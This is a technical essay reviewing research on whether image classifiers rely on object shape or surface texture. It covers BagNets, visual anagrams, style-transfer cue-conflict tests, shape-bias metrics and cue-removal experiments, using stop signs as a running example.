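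Brendel and Bethge could also trace which patches supported each label. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. They identified book jackets mainly by their text, and confused them with T-shirts and websites that had text. A BagNet trained on road signs could presumably use the letters of STOP in the same way, but would have trouble telling STOP from POTS unless a patch was wide enough to show neighbouring letters together.

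The BagNets show that most of ImageNet can be classified without information about how the parts of an object fit together, so a high score on ImageNet is not evidence that a network uses global shape. They do not show that local texture alone is enough, because a patch can contain an eye, a beak or the corner of a sign. What counts as local also depends on the sign's size in the image, since a 33-pixel patch could contain the entire octagon of a stop sign 30 pixels across.

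Ordinary networks may not work like BagNets, because they can use the arrangement of parts and might well do so. To test this, Brendel and Bethge blanked out parts of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, widely separated parts contribute independently, so the effect of removing them all equals the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 (a close relative of VGG-19) for parts more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper and more accurate networks, in which the effect of one part depended more on the others.

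VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when the researchers replaced photographs with synthetic images that kept the local patterns but jumbled their positions, although people found many of these images hard to recognise. But the method builds the images by matching statistics from a network's own hidden layers, so they may preserve the features such a network uses better than those people use. The method also failed for ResNets. The comparison with BagNets is therefore fairly convincing for VGG-16 and weaker for the networks that followed it.

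### Same parts, different object

Another way to test whether networks use the arrangement of parts is to change the arrangement while keeping the parts. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) did this with animal silhouettes. They cut each one across the middle, flipped the bottom half from left to right and rejoined the halves. This made the animals harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the networks. Changes intended to make the networks' training and design more like the brain did not make them more sensitive to arrangement.

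Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip does not change symmetrical shapes. A stop sign's octagon, for example, would look the same afterwards.

Another reason the octagon is an awkward test case is that its outline differs from a circle's only in its finer components, those that repeat eight or more times in a full turn. A conference abstract, *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, describes people as much more sensitive than networks to the coarse components, which vary slowly around the outline. That advantage would help a driver see that a sign is round rather than triangular, but would be less help in telling an octagon from a disc.

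The best current test of arrangement uses visual anagrams, which work like STOP and POTS. Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make sets of sixteen square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one order and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. They made 72 of these pairs from nine kinds of animal, and counted a pair as correct only if the model named both animals. Random guessing would get one pair in 81 right. A model that ignored the order of the pieces would give both pictures the same label, so it would never get a pair right.

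The scores of the 86 trained models varied enormously:

| Model | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets (three patch sizes) | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, a standard CNN | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2, a transformer that learned from images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, a transformer that learned to match images with text | 77.8% |

The best models scored nearly as well as people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels had similar accuracy on ImageNet, at 75.0% and 76.4%, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. The conclusion that deep networks have no access to global shape therefore no longer holds in general. Even ResNet-50 scored well above chance, which suggests that it is somewhat sensitive to arrangement.

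Rearranging the pieces creates new local patterns at the seams, which the models could be using. The BagNets scored close to chance even though their patches can straddle the seams, so seam patterns up to 33 pixels wide are not enough to solve the pairs.

Doshi and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. When they let each patch in the middle layers of DINOv2 draw information only from patches one or two steps away, the model's score dropped sharply. Blocking those nearby patches instead barely changed the score. The transformer trained on ImageNet labels depended less on distant patches. These results are more informative than the scores alone because they link success on the task to a calculation that combines distant parts of the image.

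Some of the spread in the scores may have causes other than sensitivity to arrangement. The pictures imitate paintings, and a model that has trouble with painted animals would score badly even if it were sensitive to arrangement. SigLIP chose its answers by comparing the image with text, while other models used classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, so their scores are not entirely comparable. But the models also differed in a separate analysis that did not depend on the chosen labels. ResNet-50 represented two different animals made of the same pieces as more alike than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces, while the later layers of EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring transformer, did the reverse.

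Newer work also examines what shape tests measure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, define shape as including both the silhouette and distinctive local structures. In their example, an iPod and a comic book are both rectangles, so only the local structures tell them apart. They found that "shape" in the best-known test, which gives one object the surface of another, corresponds mainly to edges rather than silhouettes. A network could therefore score high on shape in that test while making little use of the whole outline.

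On American roads, the outline alone identifies a stop sign, but a classifier has little need to learn the whole outline. All eight corners are alike, and if no other object it is trained to label has 135-degree corners, finding one or two of them works as well as finding the octagon. Training photographs rarely show such corners in the wrong places, so ignoring their arrangement would cause few errors in training. Testing the classifier on images of scattered corners and on signs reading POTS would show whether it uses the arrangement or only the parts.

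## Shape against texture in the same image

To test whether shape or texture has more influence on recognition, researchers combine the shape of one object with the surface of another and record which object people and networks identify. Baker and colleagues did this on a small scale with their filled silhouettes, such as the teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The claim that CNNs are biased towards texture comes from a much larger experiment of this kind.

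### Texture as a pattern and as a statistic

A texture is a repeating surface pattern, such as honeycomb, that stays recognisable in a small patch. A single stop sign is not a texture, since one patch might show part of the S and another only plain red. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. By this definition, one bottle is an object, but many bottles side by side are a texture, and so is a wall of stop signs.

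A computer needs a numerical description of a texture in order to copy it. The vision scientist Béla Julesz had conjectured that statistics of the pixels could describe a texture completely, so that two images with the same statistics would look like the same material. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, took their statistics from a CNN instead. Each filter in a layer produces a map of its responses across the image. For every pair of filters i and j, the researchers multiplied the two responses F at each position k and added up the products:

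G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

The result is large if the two filters tend to respond strongly in the same places. The table of results for all pairs of filters is called a Gram matrix.

Suppose an image has four positions. A filter for red responds with (1, 1, 0, 1), and a filter for vertical edges responds with (1, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the two responses at each position and adding the products gives 2. The sum is still 2 if the positions are shuffled in the same way for both filters. The Gram matrix therefore records that red and vertical edges occur together, but not where.

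This description loses the overall arrangement but keeps local structure, because a filter in a later layer responds to a whole patch of the image. When Gatys and colleagues generated an image from the Gram matrices of an ordinary photograph, pieces of the scene appeared in the wrong places, and using more layers produced larger pieces. A "texture" in this sense can contain an eye, a wheel or a letter. The method copied many natural textures almost perfectly but sometimes failed on very regular man-made ones, such as brick walls.

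The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the Gram matrices from the last pooling layer of VGG-19. Its top five guesses included the correct ImageNet label for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. This may not show that texture is enough for ImageNet, because a "texture" statistic from that layer could include the shape of a whole object. Kim and colleagues list the area that can affect one of VGG-19's last filter responses as 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel image.

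Researchers still use the same statistic, for instance in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), but its connection with human vision is not certain. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes it only as "thought to capture" what matters for perceiving texture.

### Giving a cat the skin of an elephant

Style transfer uses this statistic to combine two pictures. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed it to render photographs in the style of paintings, but it works with any two images. To give a cat the skin of an elephant, a program goes through four steps:

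1. It runs the photograph of the cat through VGG-19 and stores the response P of every filter at every position in one of the later layers.
2. It runs a close-up of elephant skin through the same network and stores the Gram matrices A from several layers.
3. It runs an image of random noise through the network, and measures how far its responses F differ from the cat's and how far its Gram matrices G differ from the skin's.
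4. It changes the pixels slightly to reduce a weighted sum of the two differences, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the sum stops falling.

The weights of the network stay fixed throughout, and only the picture changes. Leaving out a scaling factor in the second term, the quantity that the program reduces is

total = α · ½ Σ (F_ik − P_ik)² + β · Σ (G_ij − A_ij)²

where the second sum runs over several layers. The first term compares responses position by position, so it penalises an ear in the wrong place. The second has no positions in it, and is small if patches all over the picture resemble elephant skin. The numbers α and β set the balance. With a large α the picture is a cat with a slightly odd coat, and with a large β it is a sheet of skin with hardly any cat. There is usually no image that satisfies both terms completely, and Gatys and colleagues say that content and style "cannot be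 completely disentangled".

The first term preserves whatever a later layer responds to, including contours inside the object, such as those of the eyes. Neither term refers specifically to an outline. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define an object's shape as all the contours that describe its form, not just its silhouette.

In their best-known example, an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph of the cat a tabby with 71.1% probability. It labelled the version with elephant skin an Indian elephant with 63.9% probability, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

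### How people and networks answered

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and aeroplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, clock, knife, bottle and keyboard). They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, and kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer to make five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. They left 80 of these out of the analysis of bias because their shape and texture came from the same category.

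Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a fifth of a second of visual noise. They then had a second and a half to click the icon for one of 16 categories. The neutral instructions told them there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers gave the same images to the networks and converted their ImageNet labels into the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" became "cat".

An answer could match the shape, the texture or neither. The researchers left out the last group and calculated

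shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where each N is the number of answers that match that cue. If 30 answers match the shape, 70 match the texture and 50 match neither, the shape bias is 30/100, or 30%.

| Who answered | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

In the researchers' earlier tests with simpler pictures, the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on drawings of edges. But networks trained on photographs may fail on drawings because drawings are unfamiliar, whatever cues the networks use. The mixed images were meant to avoid this problem by looking more like photographs.

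Several control experiments supported the main result. People told to ignore the textures answered almost exactly like the first group, and people told to ignore the shapes still showed a substantial shape bias. Deeper, wider and more compact networks also showed a texture bias, as did one trained on a different collection of photographs. When the researchers pasted textures into silhouettes instead of using style transfer, people still favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker.

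Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by local texture rather than global shape. They did not consider this a fixed property of CNNs, because a ResNet-50 trained on images repainted in random styles favoured shape in the same test. Later accounts often omitted this qualification.

### What the surface carries with it

The conclusion depends on the shape cue containing only shape and the texture cue containing only texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture in these images also includes colours, contours and parts of silhouettes. One of their examples combines the shape of a boat with a texture taken from chairs.

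This objection is strongest for man-made objects, which make up 11 of the 16 categories. For many of these, Geirhos and colleagues typically used pictures of many such objects together, because a clock, for example, has no surface that fills a picture as an elephant's skin does. A network that classifies an aeroplane covered in clock faces as a clock may well have recognised a small round dial with hands. The test counts that answer as texture, although it could equally be evidence that the network uses local shape.

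Kim and colleagues used many networks to check whether the textures still contained shape information. If they did not, a network's accuracy on the textures in each category should be unrelated to its accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings of the same categories. They found a noticeable correlation, which suggests that some shape remained in the textures.

Colour leakage matters less for the original categories than it would for signs. Cats and elephants come in a limited range of browns and greys, but red is one of the main cues for a stop sign, and style transfer would copy the red along with the pattern.

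### How much of the picture each cue fills

The original photographs had white backgrounds, but style transfer covered these with texture too. In the image of a cat with elephant skin, the skin texture fills the whole picture, while the cat's shape takes up only part of it. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture in a CNN, because a CNN adds up local evidence from the whole image.

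A direct test supports them. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, took the original mixed images and an ordinary ResNet-50, and changed only the pictures:

| Change to the mixed images | Shape bias | Answers that match either cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
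| White background, complete objects only | 72.8% | 66.5% |
| White background, object shrunk to 50% | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| White background, object shrunk to 25% | 89.1% | 42.7% |

With no change to its weights, the network went from favouring texture to favouring shape when the researchers removed the texture around the object. The white background also makes the outline easier to see, so this change strengthens the shape cue as well as weakening the texture cue. The landscape background is a useful check because it removes the surplus texture without leaving a clean white border around the object, and it still more than doubled the shape bias.

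Object size matters because halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its surface area. The results for the smallest objects are less informative, because fewer than half of the answers matched either the shape or the texture.

The result seems to conflict with those of Baker and colleagues and of Geirhos and colleagues, whose filled silhouettes also had white backgrounds but did not produce such a clear preference for shape. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to the contours inside the object, which style transfer keeps and a filled silhouette loses. That is plausible, and it implies that the "shape" classifiers preferred in their test was partly local.

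They also ran an experiment with artificial images, in which they could control the size of each cue. They trained an 18-layer CNN on pairs chosen from three shapes, three textures and four colours, then tested it on pairs whose cues belonged to different labels. Its predictions tended to match whichever cue covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest cues, the preferences reversed, and when the sizes were matched, they saw no general preference for shape, texture or colour. Cues that varied more within a class, or that appeared in fewer of its training images, had less influence on the network's predictions.

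These findings suggest that 22% is ResNet-50's shape bias for one mixture of shape and texture, rather than a fixed property of the network.

### Could people see the textures?

The high figure for people is also questionable. Burgert and colleagues point out that the icons people clicked on showed silhouettes, so a person who was unsure could match the outline in the picture to the outline on a button. The control group told to name the texture doesn't rule this out, because its answer screen had the same icons.

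Many of the textures were also hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. A person who can identify the cat but not the skin would naturally answer "cat", whichever cue they would otherwise prefer.

People also disagreed with one another, more about texture than about shape. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. On a new set of images that the researchers designed to be clearer, 66 people reached 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, with accuracies of 99% and 87%. This comparison somewhat favours the new images, because each showed a single cue while the old ones mixed two. But the researchers' point about mixing is that single cues are easier to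 recognise partly because no other cue interferes with them.

When CNNs trained on ImageNet could predict any of the 1,000 labels, their top prediction matched the shape in 4% of images on average and the texture in 21%. About three quarters of their predictions therefore matched neither cue, and the shape bias excludes these.

The usual procedure hides some of this by considering only labels that belong to the test's categories. In Kim and colleagues' example, a network's first three choices for a picture are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". The test has no rabbit category, so the procedure records "cat" and credits the network with recognising a cat, even though its first choice was "rabbit".

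This is a serious problem when judging whether a network recognised the object, but it affects the ratio less. In the same paper, VGG-16's shape bias rose from 9.9% with all the labels to 11.3% with the shorter list, and AlexNet's rose from 20.0% to 26.4%. Both figures for the shorter list are lower than those Geirhos and colleagues reported for the same two designs, probably because the two teams used separately trained copies.

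### The trouble with a ratio

A separate criticism concerns the formula and would apply even to perfect images. Suppose one model's answers match the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, and another's match them in 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues point out that both have the same shape bias:

8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8

The first model recognised neither cue in 90% of the images, while the second recognised one cue in every image, so it would be odd to call the two models equally good at using shape.

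The ratio can also rise when a model gets worse. A model that matches the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 60% has a shape bias of 25%. If damage to the model reduces its texture matches to 20%, its shape bias rises to 50%, although it is no better at recognising shapes. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, the networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs while their shape bias went up.

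### Measuring each cue by itself

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate images. It uses 20 groups of ImageNet classes, ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each group has 300 images. To make a shape image, the researchers isolate the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches of several sizes from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearrange them.

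The score depends on how high the correct label ranks among all of a network's labels. If r is the rank of the correct label for an image and N is the number of images,

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r

A network that ranks the correct label first, second and fourth on three images scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. Each network gets separate scores for shape and texture, so readers can see when it does poorly on both. The researchers also calculate a shape preference by dividing the shape score by the sum of the two scores.

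| Model | Type | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Preference for shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | CNN limited to small patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | CNN limited to small patches | 0.24 | 0.80 | 23% |
| AlexNet | Early CNN | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39% |
| VGG-16 | CNN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
| ResNet-152 | Deeper CNN | 0.64 | 0.52 | 55% |
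| ViT-B | Vision transformer | 0.72 | 0.64 | 53% |
| Swin-B | Transformer with local windows | 0.80 | 0.75 | 52% |
| CMT-B | Transformer with convolutions | 0.89 | 0.62 | 59% |

The BagNets behaved as expected of models that see only small patches, which is some evidence that the test works. Among the CNNs, those that could combine information over larger areas generally scored higher on shape and lower on texture. ResNet-50 had no clear preference on this test, whereas the mixed images give it a shape bias of only 22%. The transformers scored higher on shape than the CNNs, but their training also altered the images in additional ways, so their design may not fully explain the difference. Large transformers from the DINOv2 and OpenCLIP families, which were trained on far more images, also favoured shape.

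Scoring shape and texture separately also changes the interpretation of some earlier results. One ResNet-50, trained on images altered to mislead it, had a shape bias of 74% on the mixed images. On the new test it scored lower than the ordinary ResNet-50 for both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57). Its high shape bias therefore did not mean that it had become better at recognising contours.

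The new test has weaknesses too. The shape and texture scores come from different objects, so a preference of 50% means that a network recognises an hourglass from its contours about as easily as a coral from its surface, not that it gives the two cues equal weight in a single object. The preference also depends on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues used classes without a distinctive shape or surface, most of the expected differences between training methods disappeared. They had judged their test partly by whether it showed those differences, which is slightly circular. The shape images, which are white contours on black, are also unlike photographs, although the networks still chose the correct label first for 46% of them.

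### An octagon with another sign's surface

The original experiment still shows that when shape and texture conflicted in its images, CNNs usually chose the texture's category and people usually chose the shape's. The icons and unclear textures probably exaggerate the difference, but the networks did at least respond differently from people to the same images.

A classifier that favours texture over shape when the two conflict may not need texture to recognise an object. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points to a label for a matching surface and 2 for a matching shape, and no other label scores more than 1. In every mixed image, the surface's label scores 3 and the shape's label scores 2, so the shape bias is 0%. But if the surface is missing, the shape's 2 points are still enough for the correct label. Burgert and colleagues distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it, and they measure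 reliance by removing cues instead of setting them against each other.

There seems to be no published test of this kind on stop signs, and none of the 16 categories in the original experiment is a road sign. A simple version would put the surface of a yellow warning sign on an octagon, and the surface of a stop sign on the warning sign's diamond. If a classifier labelled 30 of 100 yellow octagons as stop signs, 60 as warning signs and 10 as speed limits, its shape bias on them would be 33%, or 30 of the 90 answers that matched either the shape or the surface.

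Style transfer would be a poor way to make these images because it would spread red across the background and scatter fragments of the letters over the sign. A classifier that used those fragments would be counted as using texture. Since a sign is flat, one could instead paste the other sign's face inside the octagon. That face is mostly one colour with a word or symbol on it, so the test would set the outline against colour and lettering. Separating the effects of colour and lettering would require some images that change only the colour and others that change only the lettering.

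The result might also depend on how far away the sign is. An octagon 100 pixels wide has about 8,300 pixels of surface and an outline about 330 pixels long, a ratio of 25 to 1. At a width of 10 pixels, the ratio is 2.5 to 1. If Wolff and Wolff are right about the number of pixels, the same classifier could classify a nearby sign by its surface and a distant one by its outline, until the sign became too small for its corners to show.

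A yellow octagon is not a legal sign on American roads, so neither "stop" nor "warning" is clearly the correct label for it. The outline and surface of an ordinary stop sign both indicate "stop", so a classifier with a shape bias of 0% could label every one correctly. It might even use the octagon to recognise a sign in a greyscale frame, where the red is missing.

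## Removing one cue at a time

Setting the octagon against the red is one way to find out which cue a classifier uses. Another is to take the red out of an ordinary photograph of a stop sign, leave everything else alone, and see whether the classifier still gives the right label. A conflict between cues measures preference, which is the cue that decides the label when two cues disagree. Removing a cue measures reliance, which is how much accuracy on ordinary images falls without that cue. A convenient way to report reliance is the share of accuracy that remains:

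accuracy kept = accuracy without the cue / accuracy on the original images

If a classifier labels 95 of 100 photographs correctly in colour and 76 of the same 100 correctly in greyscale, it keeps 80% (76/95) of its accuracy. A higher percentage means the classifier relies less on colour.

A network's preference for shape can be a poor guide to how it uses shape. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, took 2,400 ImageNet photographs and used Gram matrices to make two jumbled versions of each, which kept the local patterns but lost the overall arrangement. They then tested whether a network's final layer represented the original as the odd one out of the three, where guessing would be right a third of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 picked out the original in 69.4% of trials, and people did so in 85.5%. A ResNet-50 trained on images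 repainted in random styles was right in only 52.6%, although it had the highest shape bias of the networks they tested on the mixed images.

That network had learned to ignore surface style without becoming more sensitive to the arrangement of the whole object. The test measures sensitivity to arrangement rather than reliance on it, since a network can respond differently to a jumbled picture and still label it correctly. But Doshi and colleagues found something similar with their visual anagrams, which do require correct labels. Three training methods that raised shape bias had little or no effect on the anagram scores, and shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in those scores across all their models.

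Removing one cue can also mislead, because a network may still classify the image correctly from the remaining cues. Removing two cues at once reduces this problem. When Burgert and colleagues did this, networks kept the most accuracy with only shape left, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour.

### Greyscale, smoothing and shuffling

Burgert and colleagues used one main operation for each kind of cue. To remove colour, they converted pictures to greyscale. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted towards those of similar colour. In a picture of an elephant, for example, the skin becomes smooth because its shades are similar, while the boundary between the elephant and the sky stays fairly sharp.

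The researchers disrupted shape by cutting the picture into a grid of square patches and shuffling them. In a 224-pixel image, a 3 by 3 grid gives patches about 75 pixels wide, which can hold a whole head or wheel. The researchers call shuffling at this size "suppressing global shape". A 6 by 6 grid gives patches about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts also go through many of the parts, and they call shuffling at this size "suppressing local shape".

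None of these operations isolates a cue completely. The researchers scored the altered images for fine detail and for edges, with the original image scoring 1 on both. After the bilateral filter, fine detail scored 0.52 and edges 0.80, so an image "without texture" still has about half its fine detail. After shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid, the score for fine detail stayed at 1.00 and the score for edges fell to 0.18.

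Removing cues would affect a close-up of a stop sign differently from a photograph of an elephant. The filter would change little, because the sign's face is already smooth. Shuffling would scatter the letters, and greyscale would remove the red but leave the octagon and the word intact.

### What people and networks lost

The main experiment used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people each saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. They then chose a category name from an alphabetical list or pressed a button marked "not clear". The list did not include the silhouette icons that may have biased people towards shape in the cue-conflict experiment.

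The networks saw the same images. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a total probability above 50%. The table gives the percentage of accuracy that people and some of the networks kept:

| Who answered | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
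| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling hurt the basic ResNet-50 most and the filter hurt it least. If it recognised objects mainly by their surfaces, the order should have been reversed, since shuffling leaves the surface patterns intact. The same design had a shape bias of 22% on the mixed images, but that preference for texture is poor evidence that it needs texture to recognise ordinary objects. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and that the older ones depend heavily on local shape.

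"Local shape" is a slightly misleading name for what the 6 by 6 grid removes. A network like a BagNet, which uses small patches and ignores their positions, would lose little from shuffling 37-pixel patches, except for features that the cuts split. ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy, so it must need something larger than a patch or be sensitive to the cuts themselves. It kept 83% with patches twice as wide. It may therefore rely most on parts between about 37 and 75 pixels across, which are larger than fine texture but smaller than the outline of the whole object.

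Modern training raised ResNet-50 from 28% to 62% on the 6 by 6 grid without changing its design, so the weakness isn't inherent to CNNs. EfficientNet did no better than the basic ResNet-50, but it was trained on larger images, so the 224-pixel test images may have put it at a disadvantage.

The gap between the networks and people depends partly on the scoring. When the researchers accepted a network's highest-scoring category, however low its probability, the basic ResNet-50's score on the 6 by 6 grid rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, almost level with people. The order of the cues stayed the same: greyscale caused the smallest losses and shuffling on the finer grid caused the largest.

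### Medical and satellite images

Everyday photographs may favour shape simply because shape is what distinguishes the categories. To test this, Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical datasets and five sets of satellite or aerial images, and compared them with five sets of everyday photographs. Because the datasets had different numbers of classes, they corrected for guessing:

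accuracy kept = (accuracy without the cue − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 10%. A network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% therefore keeps (50 − 10)/(90 − 10), or half, of its accuracy above chance.

The results differed across the three fields. On everyday photographs, disrupting shape did the most damage, as in the first experiment. On most of the medical datasets, the networks depended strongly on colour, which is plausible for skin lesions and stained tissue. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour. On the satellite images, reducing texture caused large losses in all five datasets, and converting the images to greyscale caused noticeable losses too. The researchers suggest that many of these classes, such as farmland and housing, consist of a repeating pattern and have no characteristic outline.

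Networks trained on ImageNet before the satellite images lost up to 20% less when texture or colour was removed than networks trained only on satellite images.

The medical results are more relevant to stop signs than the ImageNet average. A car can be any colour, so colour does little to help a network recognise many categories of everyday objects. Road signs are more like stained tissue, because their makers choose a colour for each type of sign. A sign classifier could therefore lose far more in greyscale than the 8% that ResNet-50 lost on everyday objects.

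### Easy images and false edges

Burgert and colleagues chose their 800 photographs by running a ResNet-50 over the ImageNet validation set, keeping those it classified most confidently, and adding a few by hand. Photographs classified so confidently probably contain more evidence than the network needs to classify them, so removing one cue should impair classification less than it would for a typical photograph.

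The results for the whole of ImageNet support this suspicion. Across its 1,000 classes, the basic ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on average when texture was reduced, compared with 80% on the selected images. Some of this difference must come from the finer labels, because telling two breeds of dog apart takes more surface detail than telling a dog from a car. The main experiment therefore probably underestimates the texture loss in ordinary classification.

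The ranking of the cues stays the same when the images change. The average was only 24% with the patches shuffled on the 6 by 6 grid, and shuffling did more harm than removing texture for 88% of the classes. Corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, which have distinctive surfaces, were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

False edges are a more serious problem. Cutting up a picture and rearranging it creates straight lines where unrelated patches meet. A 6 by 6 grid has ten such lines across the picture and a 3 by 3 grid has four, so the condition that did most damage also added two and a half times as much false edge. To check how much this mattered, the researchers shuffled an image, copied only the narrow strips along the patch boundaries, and laid these over the intact photograph:

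| Network | 4 by 4 lines only | 4 by 4 shuffled | 8 by 8 lines only | 8 by 8 shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling always hurt performance more than the lines alone, so Burgert and colleagues are right that false edges can't explain the whole effect, though the edges may explain much of it. On the 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 lost 46 percentage points with the lines alone and 93 with shuffling. The ResNet-50 with modern training lost 45 and 66 respectively.

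The strips also hide about 12% of the picture on that grid and interrupt some real contours, so this control somewhat overstates the effect of false edges. Still, the 28% in the main experiment probably reflects both the loss of real parts and the distraction of false edges. ConvNeXtV2 was hardly affected by the strips but still lost most of its accuracy when the patches moved, so its results are better evidence that networks need intact parts.

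The researchers add that some networks may have had an advantage because their training included images with blocks erased or replaced. This would make chopped-up pictures more familiar, so a smaller loss might reflect that practice more than any difference in the cues a network uses.

### Comparing equal amounts of damage

Even if an operation removed only one cue, a sharp fall in accuracy could mean either that the network relies on that cue or that the operation destroyed more of the information that distinguishes the categories than other operations did. Nobody can say in advance how strong a blur has to be to match a given amount of shuffling. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise this objection against Burgert and colleagues in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* and propose a common scale.

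They also object that the edge scores do not measure how much a change obscures the object's category. Shifting a photograph of a cat sideways by five pixels lowers the scores a great deal, because the edges no longer line up with those of the original, but the cat is still easy to recognise.

Their alternative, the Semantic Degradation Index or SDI, measures how far an operation blurs the distinction between categories. It works as follows:

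1. A program divides each image into regions of several sizes and records how strongly patterns of different scales and directions appear in each region and colour channel. These measurements follow fixed formulas, so no neural network is involved.
2. A statistical procedure finds the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in the clean images. This places every image at a point in a space of up to 15 dimensions.
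3. The program places the altered images in the same space and calculates how well the categories remain apart.

The measure of separation is J, the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them:

J = Σ n_k (μ_k − μ)² / Σ (z_i − μ_k)²

Here z_i is the position of an image, μ_k the average position of its category, n_k the number of images in that category and μ the average of all the images. In several dimensions the squares stand for squared distances. The index compares J before and after the operation:

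SDI = 1 − J(suppressed) / J(clean)

Suppose four images lie along one dimension, with two stop signs at 9 and 11 and two warning signs at 1 and 3. The category averages are 10 and 2, and the overall average is 6. The scatter between the categories is 2 × 4² + 2 × 4² = 64, and the scatter within them is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so J is 64/4, or 16. If blur moves the stop signs to 7 and 9 and the warning signs to 3 and 5, the scatter between the categories falls to 16 and the scatter within them stays at 4. J falls to 4, and the SDI is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75.

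An SDI of 0 means that the categories are as distinct as they were before the images were altered. If blurred and warped versions of the images both have an SDI of 0.75, Jiang and colleagues treat the two operations as equally damaging. A network that then loses more accuracy from the blur than from the warp relies more on texture.

They built their 800 images by the same protocol as Burgert and colleagues but changed the operations. They reduced texture with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels whatever their colour. They disrupted shape with grid distortion, which shifts the points of a grid laid over the image and smoothly stretches the areas between them. This makes straight lines wavy without cutting the image.

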